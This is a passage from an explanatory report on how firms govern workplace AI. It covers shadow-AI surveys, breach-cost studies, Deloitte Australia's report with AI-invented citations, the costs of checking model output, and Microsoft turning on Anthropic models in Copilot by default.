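Okta's finding on shared data has a bigger problem, because the question covered any AI tool or agent, including products such as Microsoft Copilot that a firm may well have approved. Among workers who used unapproved tools, 54 percent had shared internal messages and emails with AI in the past six months, 45 percent HR-related information, 39 percent confidential company documents and more than 20 percent passwords or other login details. Some of the confidential documents may have gone into approved tools. The figures do suggest that these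 workers share more in general than others. Across all workers, 29 percent had shared confidential documents, which implies about 18 percent among those who had never used an unapproved tool.

The results by country range from 31 percent in France and 32 percent in Germany to 67 percent in the United States. If workers were distributed across countries in the same proportions as executives, the sample included only about 50 workers in France, which would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if they were chosen at random. The gap with the United States is too large to be due to chance alone, but French workers may either follow the rules more closely or be less willing to admit breaking them.

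Okta also found that 90 percent of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, and concluded that many are overconfident. This is plausible, but Okta's published method does not pair executives with workers from the same firms, so the survey cannot show which executives were wrong.

Other surveys give different figures because they measure different behaviour. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71 percent of British employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, compared with 55 percent of British workers in Okta's survey. Microsoft sells an approved alternative to those tools. In a survey of 5,200 desk-based workers in six countries by the password company 1Password, 33 percent said they don't always follow AI policies, according to BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage AI and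 SaaS use safely*. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* reports on a survey of family doctors by the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank with no security product to sell. Only 15 percent of the doctors used public AI tools in their clinical practice, including 4 percent who combined them with enterprise tools. Doctors handle unusually sensitive data, so their share may well be lower than in an ordinary office.

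Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports on a survey by OneTrust, which sells AI governance software. Thirty-three percent of respondents said staff had turned to unapproved tools because their organisation was too slow to provide approved tools or processes. Respondents were describing their organisations, so this figure is not the share of employees who use unapproved tools for this reason. In Okta's survey, 57 percent of the people who used unapproved tools themselves said the approval process was too slow or difficult.

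### What IBM's breach study shows

The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, studied 602 organisations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026), which sells security products, sponsored and analysed the study. ComplexDiscovery reports that 43 percent of the sample had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20 percent a year earlier, but Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43 percent as a share of incidents. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Almost half of the shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine.

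An ordinary firm cannot use these figures to estimate how likely it is to have such an incident, because every organisation in the study had already had a breach. ComplexDiscovery adds that the sample is not random, that it changes each year and that the costs are extrapolated rather than taken from financial records. The rise from 20 to 43 percent may partly reflect a different set of organisations, or investigators who have learned to look for AI. The $400,000 cost difference does not show that shadow AI made breaches more expensive, because a firm that overlooks its employees' AI tools may also be slow to notice an intruder.

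*Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) still uses a larger figure of $670,000. That figure comes from IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) and concerns organisations with high levels of shadow AI, so it does not measure the same thing as this year's averages.

The study also found that only 29 percent of the organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34 percent. The others may have looked for it in other ways, but many probably had little idea how much they had.

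### Why surveys and network counts disagree

Surveys count people, while technical records count tools, logins or connections. Adebayo reports that 80 percent of the AI tools observed by Reco, a security vendor, operated without IT oversight, and that small companies averaged 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees. Neither figure is the share of employees who used unapproved tools. Professional Security's *Risks of shadow AI* cites 115 billion ChatGPT transactions in the records of Zscaler, another security vendor. This count is a poor guide to the number of users, because one employee can generate a great many transactions, and it doesn't show whether the employer had approved the tool.

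Four ways of measuring unapproved use can give different results that are all correct. Suppose the wholesaler has 100 office staff and has approved one chat tool. Thirty employees also use personal accounts on four other tools for work, and 12 of the 30 do so only on their phones. If everyone answers honestly, a survey finds that 30 percent of staff use unapproved tools. The network log can show at most 18 of the 30. If all four unapproved tools appear in the log, a count of tools finds that four of the five, or 80 percent, are unapproved, even if the approved tool handles nine chats out of ten. The single sign-on log shows none of the unapproved use.

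Besides its survey, Okta publishes an index based on sign-on activity at more than 20,000 organisations, covering 74 AI vendors' product suites (Enterprise DNA, 2026). The index can show how quickly company logins to AI products spread, but it will miss most of the personal accounts that workers described in the survey.

A firm should choose its method according to what it wants to decide. A survey is best for estimating how many people need training, while the network log helps the firm find tools it has never heard of. To learn whether customer data leaves the firm, it needs browser controls or another way to inspect the content.

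### Blocking tools or supplying an approved one

Blocking is most attractive where a single disclosure could do serious damage, as with patient files or an unannounced takeover. A block takes effect at once and does not depend on employees remembering the policy. It can also be narrow: with suitable browser or network controls, a firm can allow its own ChatGPT workspace and stop employees from signing in to personal accounts.

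The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless advised firms in 2026 to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it. It argued that firms cannot block every AI tool, and should set clear limits and talk openly with staff about which tools they want, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports the agency's view that employees may use unapproved tools because approved ones don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too strict. Thomson Reuters similarly warns that outright bans in government agencies tend to drive use further out of view.

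Okta's survey only partly supports this advice. Of the workers who used unapproved tools, 49 percent said the approved ones did not meet their needs, and they might switch if the company offered a better one. But 80 percent found it easier to use their own accounts, and 78 percent said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Buying a company licence will not by itself change either habit. Only 6 percent said they had not known they needed approval, so repeating the rule would probably achieve little.

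These surveys record the reasons people give at one moment and do not measure what happens after a firm blocks a tool or supplies one. A firm could test this itself by giving an approved tool to one branch two months before the others and comparing the use of personal accounts. It would need an anonymous survey as well as the network log, because after a block the log will show almost no visits to the chat site whether employees have stopped using it or moved to their phones.

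Until there is better evidence, it seems more sensible for firms to supply a good approved tool before blocking personal accounts on company devices. Employees can then move their work to the approved tool, where the firm can see more of it. An outright ban is easier to justify for a small group that handles very sensitive data, particularly if the firm can also restrict personal phones in that group's workplace.

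The NCSC's advice to talk openly also helps after a mistake. The clerk who uploaded the customer list to a personal account is usually the only person who can export the chat for the firm, delete the file and opt out of further model training. The clerk is unlikely to come forward if the firm threatens dismissal in its policy.

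## Checking text from a model before the firm relies on it

A company account gives the firm a record of the chat but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. The employee using a standalone chat tool is usually the only person who checks its output before it goes into a letter, calculation or report. Colleagues who read the finished document may not know that a model wrote part of it, so they have no reason to read that part more carefully.

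A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Letters and emails released under Australia's freedom-of-information law document one case in unusual detail, including how several people read the errors without noticing them.

### Deloitte Australia's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia, an accounting and consulting firm, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automatically penalises job seekers who do not meet their obligations. The department wanted to know whether the system worked as intended. It paid A$440,000 for the review, and Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

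Seven weeks later, a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about references that seemed not to exist. Christopher Rudge, a researcher of health and welfare law at Sydney University, had found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The journalist's list, which is in the department's *Documents released under FOI*, included two books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Rudge noticed the problem because he had never heard of one of these books and its title sounded preposterous to him.

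Deloitte told the department the same day that the errors affected only footnotes and the reference list. Emails in a second release, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI*, show that five days later the journalist had found a worse error. The report quoted a "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court's orders in a welfare case. The judge's name was Davies, the orders had no such paragraphs, and the quotation was not in them. Rudge considered this more serious than the invented books because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department followed the law.

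Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, released in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. Just before publication, its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own generative AI platform, to shorten an existing summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations from the team's source list and a style guide. Both tasks sound clerical, which may be why nobody treated them as risky. But a model completing a citation has to fill any gaps, and a plausible invented title can fit the style guide as well as a real one. MyAssist ran in a private cloud that Deloitte managed, which protected confidential data but did not ensure that the footnotes were accurate.

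According to the same letter, all team members had been trained to review outputs against source materials, and their review had corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if somebody read the output but did not check it as the firm's rules required.

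The client missed a warning too. Three days before the date of the final report, a department employee sent Deloitte a list of problems in the draft. Three footnotes linked to missing pages, and several others had stray spaces in their web addresses. The employee called these "formatting issues". Most of them probably were, but a dead link can also be the first sign that a source does not exist.

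Deloitte agreed to the department's request to repay the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, which was a little over a fifth of the price. The department also objected that Deloitte staff had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI had caused them. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report. The firm corrected the citations and the court summary, and added a statement that it had used generative AI. Deloitte told the department that the statement covered an approved tool for analysing software code, but did not say that it covered the two tasks that had produced the errors.

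Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. According to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge was less sure, because the new version sometimes had five or more real references in place of one invented reference. He inferred that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. Deloitte's list of corrections gives this some support. The first version cited six different page ranges from one of the invented books, and Deloitte replaced all six with the same book chapter, without page numbers. However, the chapter may have been in the team's source list from the start, and the software may have turned it into a book. Neither explanation means that the recommendations were wrong, but a reader of the corrected version still cannot tell which passage supports which claim.

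Australia's Department of Finance has changed the template contracts that government bodies use to hire consultants, so these bodies can now refuse the use of AI. If they allow it, the consultant may use only approved systems, must check the outputs and must keep detailed records, according to the department's *FOI 25-26/174*. The notice is undated and does not mention Deloitte, so the case may not have prompted the change. In July 2026 the Treasury proposed stricter oversight of the consulting industry, but The Straits Times' *Australia proposes overhaul of consulting sector following scandals* lists Deloitte's report as only one of several scandals.

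A year after the refund, Deloitte faced another dispute over an AI-aided report. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, describes an A$166,000 study for Western Australia on merging three universities. The study contained invented references, although this time Deloitte had disclosed that it used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading. Journalists at Guardian Australia also found wrong sums in the appendix, including two costs that add up to A$659 million but appeared as A$399 million. Stanciuc does not establish whether AI produced the sums. The state asked for its money back and later suspended Deloitte from most government contracts for three months, according to the aggregator HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

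### Why readers miss fluent errors

A person who doesn't know a source well tends to write vaguely or leave a gap for later, but a model can produce an author, publisher, year and page numbers whether or not the book exists. The invented books were attributed to a real professor and a real publisher. A reader who knew the field, as Rudge did, could find the footnote suspicious, but anyone else would have had to look the book up.

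Even people who look up references make mistakes. After the first press enquiry, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked each of Deloitte's references. In the shorter statement that accompanied the report, it marked 13 of 45 entries for review, for problems ranging from wrong dates to works it could not find. But in the main report it accepted two incompatible references to what seems to be one text on social assistance in the Netherlands. One footnote placed the text in a book and another in a journal, with the same author, title and year and almost the same pages. A checker who finds the right title online may well not check the other details.

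Employees often ask a chat tool about matters they don't know well, which makes them poor judges of the answer. They also use it to save time, and a thorough check can use up much of the time saved. Emett and colleagues recommend an on-screen warning when nobody has verified an output. That may help at first, but a warning that appears on every answer is easy to ignore.

People also check less when a system is usually right. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias, and have studied it since the 1990s, at first mostly in pilots using automated cockpit aids. Part of the explanation is that a system looks more accurate to a reviewer who misses more of its errors, which gives that reviewer even less reason to slow down. If 4 percent of drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors finds one in about every 36 drafts,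 while one who catches 40 percent finds one in about every 63.

### COSO's test of reliance

If a firm lets people check less, it needs other evidence that the output is right. For controls over financial reporting, Emett and colleagues define a firm as relying on AI when management depends on its output as part of the evidence that such a control is well designed or works.

In one example, AI software matches journal entries to supporting documents. The firm relies on the AI if managers approve the entries using only its output, but not if an employee repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items and documents the review.

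When a firm relies on text from a model, it needs the same standard of evidence as for its other financial reporting controls. It must record the prompt and the model version, and explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions. The firm needs less evidence if it doesn't rely on the text, because the reviewer's own documented work supports the approval.

The test is useful well beyond accounting because it depends on what the reviewer did. A manager who clicks "approve" 500 times without opening an invoice is still relying on the AI. When employees use personal chat accounts, the firm usually has neither the prompt nor the model version, so it cannot produce the evidence that reliance requires. An employee who uses such an account for anything important would have to redo the work.

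Emett and colleagues' treatment of samples is less convincing. They count it as non-reliance if the reviewer repeats the matching for 50 of 1,000 entries, but the firm still relies on the AI for the other 950. The sample can support a conclusion about the process as a whole, but it cannot show that a particular entry outside the sample is correct. A firm should therefore not use it to justify a single large payment or a quotation from a judge.

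### What a review catches and what it costs

Suppose the wholesaler's staff use a chat tool to draft 1,000 replies to customers, and 40 of the drafts contain a serious error, such as a wrong price. Reviewers cost €40 an hour. The table compares three levels of checking, using invented but plausible times and detection rates.

| Check | Minutes per draft | Total cost | Errors caught | Errors sent | Cost of each additional error caught |
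|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | €0 | 0 | 40 | – |
| Quick read, catches 40% | 3 | €2,000 | 16 | 24 | €125 |
| Careful read, catches 70% | 6 | €4,000 | 28 | 12 | €167 |
| Redoing the work, catches 95% | 20 | €13,333 | 38 | 2 | €933 |

The last column shows how much an error must cost before the next level of checking is worthwhile. If a wrong price typically costs the wholesaler €500, it should pay for careful reading but not for redoing every reply. If the typical error costs €50, even a quick read of everything costs more than it saves. The cost of an error depends on the use, and it may be much higher if the law holds the firm to what it told the customer.

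Careful reading of a random sample of 100 drafts would cost only €400. The sample would contain about four of the 40 errors, and the reviewer would catch about three. About 37 would still go out, so sampling is almost useless as a filter. But the reviewer would find at least one error about 94 percent of the time, and the firm would then know that it has a problem. Sampling is therefore enough where a single error is cheap or easy to correct, and where the firm will act on what the reviewer finds by changing the prompt or holding back the rest of the batch. It is not enough for rare and expensive errors, because if only two of the 1,000 drafts contained one, a sample of 100 would include neither about four times in five.

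Firms can often do better by choosing which drafts to read. Suppose 200 of the drafts quote a price or a contract term, and these contain 30 of the 40 errors. Reading those 200 carefully costs €800 and catches 21 errors. A quick read of all 1,000 catches 16 and costs more than twice as much. The firm still needs to check a small random sample of the other 800 drafts, in case it has misjudged where the errors are.

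All of this depends on the detection rate, which firms rarely know. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 earlier reviews and research agendas and still lists validation in real settings as a topic for future research. Using a rate measured in another task or profession would be unwise. A firm can measure its own rate by mixing drafts that contain known errors with the ordinary ones, then removing the planted drafts before anything goes out. The test has to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate between about 48 and 85 percent. With 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 78 percent. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a misspelt name may still accept an invented contract clause.

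### What each method leaves open

Redoing the work is the most thorough check, provided the reviewer does it before seeing the model's answer, which may otherwise steer them towards the same mistake. Even then, the check fails if the reviewer and the model work from the same incomplete file. For example, a clerk who has only the original contract will miss a later change to the price, as the model did.

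A second model is much cheaper, and Emett and colleagues include it among their validation methods. Suppose it catches 60 percent of the 40 errors in the wholesaler's drafts, and a careful reader misses 12 of the 40. If the two miss errors independently, the second model will catch about seven of those 12. If it catches only errors that the reader would have found anyway, all 12 still go out. If the second model also flags 10 percent of the 960 sound drafts, the reader receives 120 warnings, 96 of them false, and will probably start to dismiss them.

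Ordinary software catches some errors better than a person or a model does. Emett and colleagues also allow a model's output to be compared with that of deterministic algorithms, which give the same result every time. A spreadsheet formula would have caught the error in the A$399 million total at almost no cost.

Because models can invent references, a checker has to establish that each source exists, and also that it supports the claim. Deloitte's first report cited a real article under the wrong title, and the complaint was that the article supported the opposite conclusion. Deloitte disputed this, and only someone who had read the article could judge. Emett and colleagues want citations for all material outputs when a model produces forecasts or analyses. Citations make checking possible, but they also make a text look reliable to people who don't check them, and they don't reveal evidence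 that the model left out.

Checking sources is slow but often practical. The department's list for Deloitte's main report had 141 footnotes. Looking them all up, at five minutes each, would have taken about 12 hours. Checking whether each source supported its claim would have taken longer, but looking them up would have been enough to expose the invented books.

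## AI features that arrive through a software vendor

An employee who opens a chat tool knows that a model is involved, but one who uses an embedded feature may notice only a new button in a program the firm bought years ago. The firm may never have decided to buy AI, because most subscriptions to online business software let the vendor add functions mid-contract.

### From a product update to a different model

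The vendor adds the feature in a product update and turns it on or off by default, though an administrator at the firm can often change that setting. The vendor may also bring in a subprocessor, another company that handles customers' data on the vendor's behalf, and may later replace the model. The table shows who usually hears of each step and who can refuse it.

| Step | Who hears of it? | Who can refuse? |
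|---|---|---|
| A product update adds the feature | Administrators, through a notice; employees, when the button appears | Usually nobody, though an administrator may be able to hide the feature |
| A default setting turns it on | Administrators who read the notice | An administrator, if the vendor offers a switch |
| An administrator changes the switch | The administrator, and whoever the administrator tells | Whoever has authority over the administrator |
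| The vendor adds a subprocessor | Customers who read the vendor's list or subscribe to updates | The firm, by turning the feature off, objecting under the contract or leaving |
| The vendor changes the model | Administrators or readers of the vendor's blog, if the vendor announces it | Usually nobody, though some products offer a choice of models |

Most vendor notices about new AI features go to an administrator, who may know how to turn a feature on or off but not whether the legal department is allowed to send its drafts to another company. The head of that department may not be told. If nobody responds, the vendor's default setting applies.

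Under European data protection law, a vendor that handles personal data and has a customer's general permission to use subprocessors must tell the customer about each new one and give them a chance to object. The law doesn't specify how many days' notice the vendor must give. Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors and lets customers subscribe to changes, but someone at the firm has to sign up.

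### Microsoft adds Anthropic's models to Copilot

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, ran on OpenAI's models at first. On 24 September 2025 Microsoft announced that customers could also use Anthropic's Claude models in a research agent called Researcher and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents (Office 365 IT Pros, *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants*, 2025). An administrator had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own commercial terms and data processing agreement.

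In December 2025 Microsoft announced that Anthropic would become a Microsoft subprocessor on 7 January 2026, so Microsoft's product terms and data protection addendum would replace Anthropic's, according to Microsoft's documentation. From the same date, Claude would be on by default for most commercial customers outside the European Union, the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the United Kingdom. Administrators received the new setting on 8 December, which gave them 30 days to opt out before the change took effect.

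The new terms were probably an improvement for most customers, who now had one contract and could hold one company responsible for it. But data sent to Claude still left Microsoft's systems. According to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), it went to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States, whereas OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's own cloud. The firm warns that Anthropic's status as a subprocessor may therefore not satisfy companies with strict data protection requirements. Claude was also outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

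The cautious European default lasted about four months, until Microsoft introduced a separate setting for its office programs. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces Microsoft's notice. From 4 May 2026, the setting generally allowed Claude in Excel and PowerPoint for European and British customers unless an administrator changed it. A firm could have Claude in its spreadsheets while the main Anthropic setting was still off. Microsoft confirmed that the processing took place outside the EU Data Boundary.

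On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), who runs Copilot at Microsoft, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would bring Claude inside the boundary by the end of the year. Lamanna still described the main setting as off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reported that Microsoft would turn Claude on in those countries on 9 December for every customer that had not chosen a setting. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by The Register that British customers face the same deadline, although Anthropic will process their data in the United States.

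| Date | Most customers outside Europe | EU and EFTA | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Off until an administrator accepts Anthropic's terms | Same | Same |
| 7 January 2026 | On | Off | Off |
| 4 May 2026 | On | Generally on in Excel and PowerPoint, otherwise off | Same as EU and EFTA |
| 9 December 2026 (planned) | On | On, with processing due to move inside the EU Data Boundary | On, with processing in the United States |

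The table describes customers that never changed a setting. Microsoft will respect an explicit refusal, but it is retiring the option that limits Claude to the office programs. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) reports that firms that chose this option will move to "All users", the widest setting, unless they choose again.

Claude Fable 5 and other advanced models that require Anthropic to retain data remain off. Anthropic stores that data itself, outside Microsoft's customer agreement, according to Topedia Blog.

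Another Copilot setting, "flex routing", affects where requests are processed. Since April 2026, it has allowed Microsoft to send some European requests to the United States, Canada or Australia when its European data centres are short of capacity, and it too is on by default. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* warns that this could call a firm's compliance with European data protection law into question, but it also names legal mechanisms that permit such transfers, so the setting is not unlawful in itself. A firm that has promised its clients that processing will stay within Europe should check both this setting and the one for Claude.

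Microsoft also made Claude the default Copilot model in Excel and PowerPoint in May, then made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model across its office programs in July, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. Microsoft did not say whether the July change would reverse the May defaults. A firm that tested Copilot in Excel in April could therefore have had a different model in May and perhaps another in July, without changing anything itself.

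### The European Parliament turns built-in features off

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on its members' tablets because its IT department could not guarantee the security of the data. In an email obtained by Politico, the Parliament's support desk wrote that some features "use cloud services to carry out tasks that could be handled locally" (quoted in Slashdot's *EU Parliament Blocks AI Features Over Cyber, Privacy Fears*). CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns* lists writing assistants and virtual assistants among the disabled features. The measure was precautionary, and nobody had reported any harm, according to the OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026).

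The Parliament kept the features off until it knew more, whereas Microsoft's customers had to act to keep Claude off. The Parliament's approach suits an institution with sensitive papers and an IT department that can assess new features. But members lose tools that may be harmless, and some may use their own phones instead. Disabling a tablet's built-in features also doesn't turn off the AI in the applications and websites that members open on it.

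Most firms could apply the Parliament's rule more narrowly, keeping a new feature off only if it can change records or sends data to a company that has not handled that data before. The rule needs a deadline for deciding whether to turn a feature on, perhaps 30 days, or useful features will stay off because nobody has reviewed them.

### What Optro's survey measured

Optro (2026), formerly AuditBoard, surveyed more than 800 people who work in IT, security, audit, risk and compliance. Optro sells AI governance software and used the results in a press release to promote a recent acquisition. It reported that 56 percent of organisations used AI embedded in vendors' tools and 34 percent kept a formal inventory of AI models. Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps* adds that 63 percent used generative AI tools, and that 44 percent of respondents worried about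 employees' lack of awareness of embedded AI.

If both percentages describe the same organisations, 56 percent use embedded AI and only 34 percent have a formal inventory, so at least 22 percent use it without one. In the Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners, embedded features were much further behind chatbots. Owners may have fewer such features, or they may be less likely than IT and audit staff to notice them.

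The 44 percent figure measures concern among specialists, not how many employees don't recognise an AI feature. The inventory figure is also hard to interpret. A firm that records AI features in its ordinary software register might answer that it has no model inventory, while a bank might have an excellent inventory of its own credit models that omits every vendor's feature. Optro's public summary doesn't include the survey questions or explain how Optro chose respondents. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that embedded AI is common in organisations with such specialists, but weak evidence of how many of those organisations have lost track of it.

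### Listing features instead of products

A list of approved products could have kept the same single entry for Copilot throughout 2026 while Microsoft changed the default, the contract terms and the model. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* makes the same point about Claude, whose availability and controls differ between Copilot Chat, Researcher, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. An organisation that assumes Claude is either on or off across all of them may be wrong about some.

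An inventory of features therefore needs a separate entry for each function that has its own setting or does a different job. The wholesaler's entry for Copilot in Excel might contain the following:

- **Setting:** Claude allowed for all users, by Microsoft's default since 4 May
- **Use:** the accounts department compares supplier statements with its own records
- **Processing:** Anthropic, in the United States, under Microsoft's terms
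- **Owner:** the head of accounts
- **Last test:** 12 March

This entry shows that the last test took place before the default changed. A complete entry would also record what the feature can read. If the feature is an assistant with access to the firm's files, what it can read needs a separate assessment.

The firm should start the inventory with the software it pays for, because a search for AI products will miss features that came with other software. An administrator opens each application's settings and records every AI switch and whether it is on or off. Vendor notices are not a safe substitute. In one notice in spring 2026, Microsoft said that the setting for Excel and PowerPoint, on by default in Europe, would extend to Word in the summer, but in another, dated 30 April, it said that Claude would be off by default for editing Word documents in Europe.

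The settings show which features employees can use, but not how they use them. TechTarget's *The next enterprise AI problem is visibility* therefore recommends asking how employees use the features and what information the features access. Each department head can answer much of this by showing the administrator a normal day's work. A small firm could start with applications that hold payment, customer or staff data, and list minor functions such as grammar suggestions together on a single line.

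### Retesting after a change the firm did not make

A vendor may improve a model's average accuracy and still make it worse for a particular customer. Suppose the wholesaler's accounting software reads 10,000 incoming documents a month, and the vendor replaces the model. The figures in the table are invented.

| Document type | Documents a month | Misread by the old model | Misread by the new model |
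|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 8,000 | 240 (3%) | 120 (1.5%) |
| Delivery notes | 1,500 | 60 (4%) | 45 (3%) |
| Credit notes | 500 | 20 (4%) | 80 (16%) |
| All | 10,000 | 320 (3.2%) | 245 (2.5%) |

The vendor can truthfully announce that the new model makes 23 percent fewer errors. When the software reads a supplier's credit note as an invoice, however, the wholesaler pays money it should have deducted. If such an error costs €120 on average and any other error €10, the monthly cost of errors still rises from €5,400 to €11,250.

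A random sample of 200 documents would probably miss this, because it would contain only about ten credit notes and the model would misread one or two of them. A better test uses a fixed set of, say, 100 documents of each type, with correct answers that somebody has already worked out. The firm runs the set through the feature before any change and stores the results, because it may not be able to use the old model later.

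After the update, the firm runs the same set again. Suppose the old model misread four of the 100 credit notes and the new one misreads 16, two of which the old one also misread. The models then differ on 16 documents, and the new one is wrong on 14 of them. If both were equally accurate, a result at least this bad for the new model would occur about once in 500 tests. Outputs can vary from run to run, so the firm should also repeat the test without an update to see how much the results normally change.

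The vendor may not announce the update, so the firm also needs a routine check. Each month, an employee could compare 30 new credit notes with what the software recorded and report a problem if there are four or more errors. This check would cause a false alarm in about 3 percent of months with the old model, and would detect the problem with the new model in the first month about 73 percent of the time.

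The legal team in COSO's guidance solved a similar problem by going back to an earlier version. If the wholesaler's vendor doesn't offer this, the wholesaler can keep the feature for invoices, where the update helped, and have employees enter the credit notes. This costs €1,000 a month, at three minutes per credit note and €40 an hour, compared with €7,200 for the additional errors on credit notes. The wholesaler should also send the vendor the 16 credit notes the new model misread in the test and run the whole set again after any repair.

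### What a firm can ask of its vendor

For most firms, the right to switch a feature off is the most useful option, because they can use it without needing the vendor's agreement each time. Administrators can still disable Claude in Copilot after 9 December, according to Topedia Blog. Microsoft says that since spring 2026 they can also limit it to chosen users or groups, so the wholesaler could try it in one department first.

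The switch can take several hours to take effect, according to Berry (2026) of Directions on Microsoft, and some Copilot functions are available only with Anthropic's models. A firm that turns Claude off is left with an OpenAI model, which may not be the version it tested.

A notice period helps only if it gives the firm enough time to prepare. Thirty days is plenty for changing a setting, but tight for consulting a lawyer, running a test and training employees. A firm could ask for 60 or 90 days' notice of new subprocessors and model changes, sent to a named person. Redress Compliance's *Why Microsoft's AI Terms Deserve Scrutiny in 2026* claims that Microsoft often changes its AI features, processing locations and third-party models without notifying business customers directly. However, Redress earns money by advising on such contracts, and Microsoft did notify administrators in the Claude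 case. Longer notice would delay improvements. IDM reports that Jared Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at Work, told Fortune that "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill". At that pace, a customer with 90 days' notice would usually be at least one model behind.

COSO's guidance recommends recording the model version for important uses, but a vendor's logs may not include it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthrophic Models by Default* found that Copilot's audit records captured some information about Researcher, but that working out whether it had used Claude or an OpenAI model took "guesswork". That was before the January change, and Microsoft may have improved the records since. Copilot shows on screen when Claude is in use, but that doesn't help someone who investigates a faulty report months later.

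European data protection law entitles a firm to audit a vendor that handles personal data for it. Large vendors usually offer reports by independent auditors instead, and a small firm could hardly afford to send an auditor of its own. Such a report can show whether the vendor and its subprocessors protect the data, but the firm still has to test for itself whether the model reads credit notes correctly.

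In theory, a customer's strongest power over a vendor is the right to leave. A contract can let the customer leave without penalty, with a refund and a usable copy of its data, if it objects to a new subprocessor or if accuracy falls below an agreed level. Who pays for errors made before then is a question of liability. In practice, a firm that keeps its email, documents and calendars with Microsoft is unlikely to leave over one feature. It can more easily replace a program that only reads invoices, especially if employees still know how to do the work by hand.

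### The case for central updates, and the small customer's position

Microsoft argues that customers benefit when one company manages the models for them. Verdict's *Microsoft and Anthropic partner to advance Copilot AI agents* reports the company's claim that Copilot automatically applies the right model for each task under the same security and governance controls. Lamanna adds that customers can adopt new models as the best one for a task changes, without giving up familiar controls.

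Much of this is convincing. Few small firms can compare models as well as Microsoft can, and a central update can fix a security flaw for every customer at once. Supporting many old versions would be expensive, and may be impossible after a developer retires a model. Freezing the version would have protected the wholesaler's credit notes but left twice as many errors in its invoices.

However, the vendor chooses a model for all its customers and must also consider its own costs and capacity. Microsoft introduced flex routing because it was short of computing capacity in Europe. The benefits of central updates also don't justify sending a customer's data to a new company by default. Microsoft already separates updating a model from sharing data with a new company, since administrators must opt in to use the Claude models that retain data. It could have required the same for the others, although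 fewer customers would then have used them.

A small customer can do little to change such a decision. If the wholesaler pays €25 a month for each of 100 employees, its subscription brings the vendor €30,000 a year. A special clause on model changes would require legal work at the start and engineering work at every update, which could easily cost more than the vendor's profit on the account. The wholesaler also can't credibly threaten to leave, because moving its files and retraining its staff would cost more than most disputes are worth. A ministry or a large bank can offer enough revenue to justify an exception, and it has lawyers who will notice when the standard terms change.

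Small firms should therefore choose large vendors partly for the settings they already offer, and save their negotiating effort for smaller vendors. The wholesaler's subscription may matter to an accounting software company with 300 customers, so the wholesaler could ask for 60 days' notice of model changes, the model version in every log entry and a way to turn the feature off for one document type. It should ask before it signs, while it can still choose a competitor.

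## What embedded assistants can read and reveal

Embedded features differ widely in what they can read. A grammar checker may read only the text on the screen. An office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on every email, chat and document its user has permission to open, including many they have never seen.

### One request, from question to log entry

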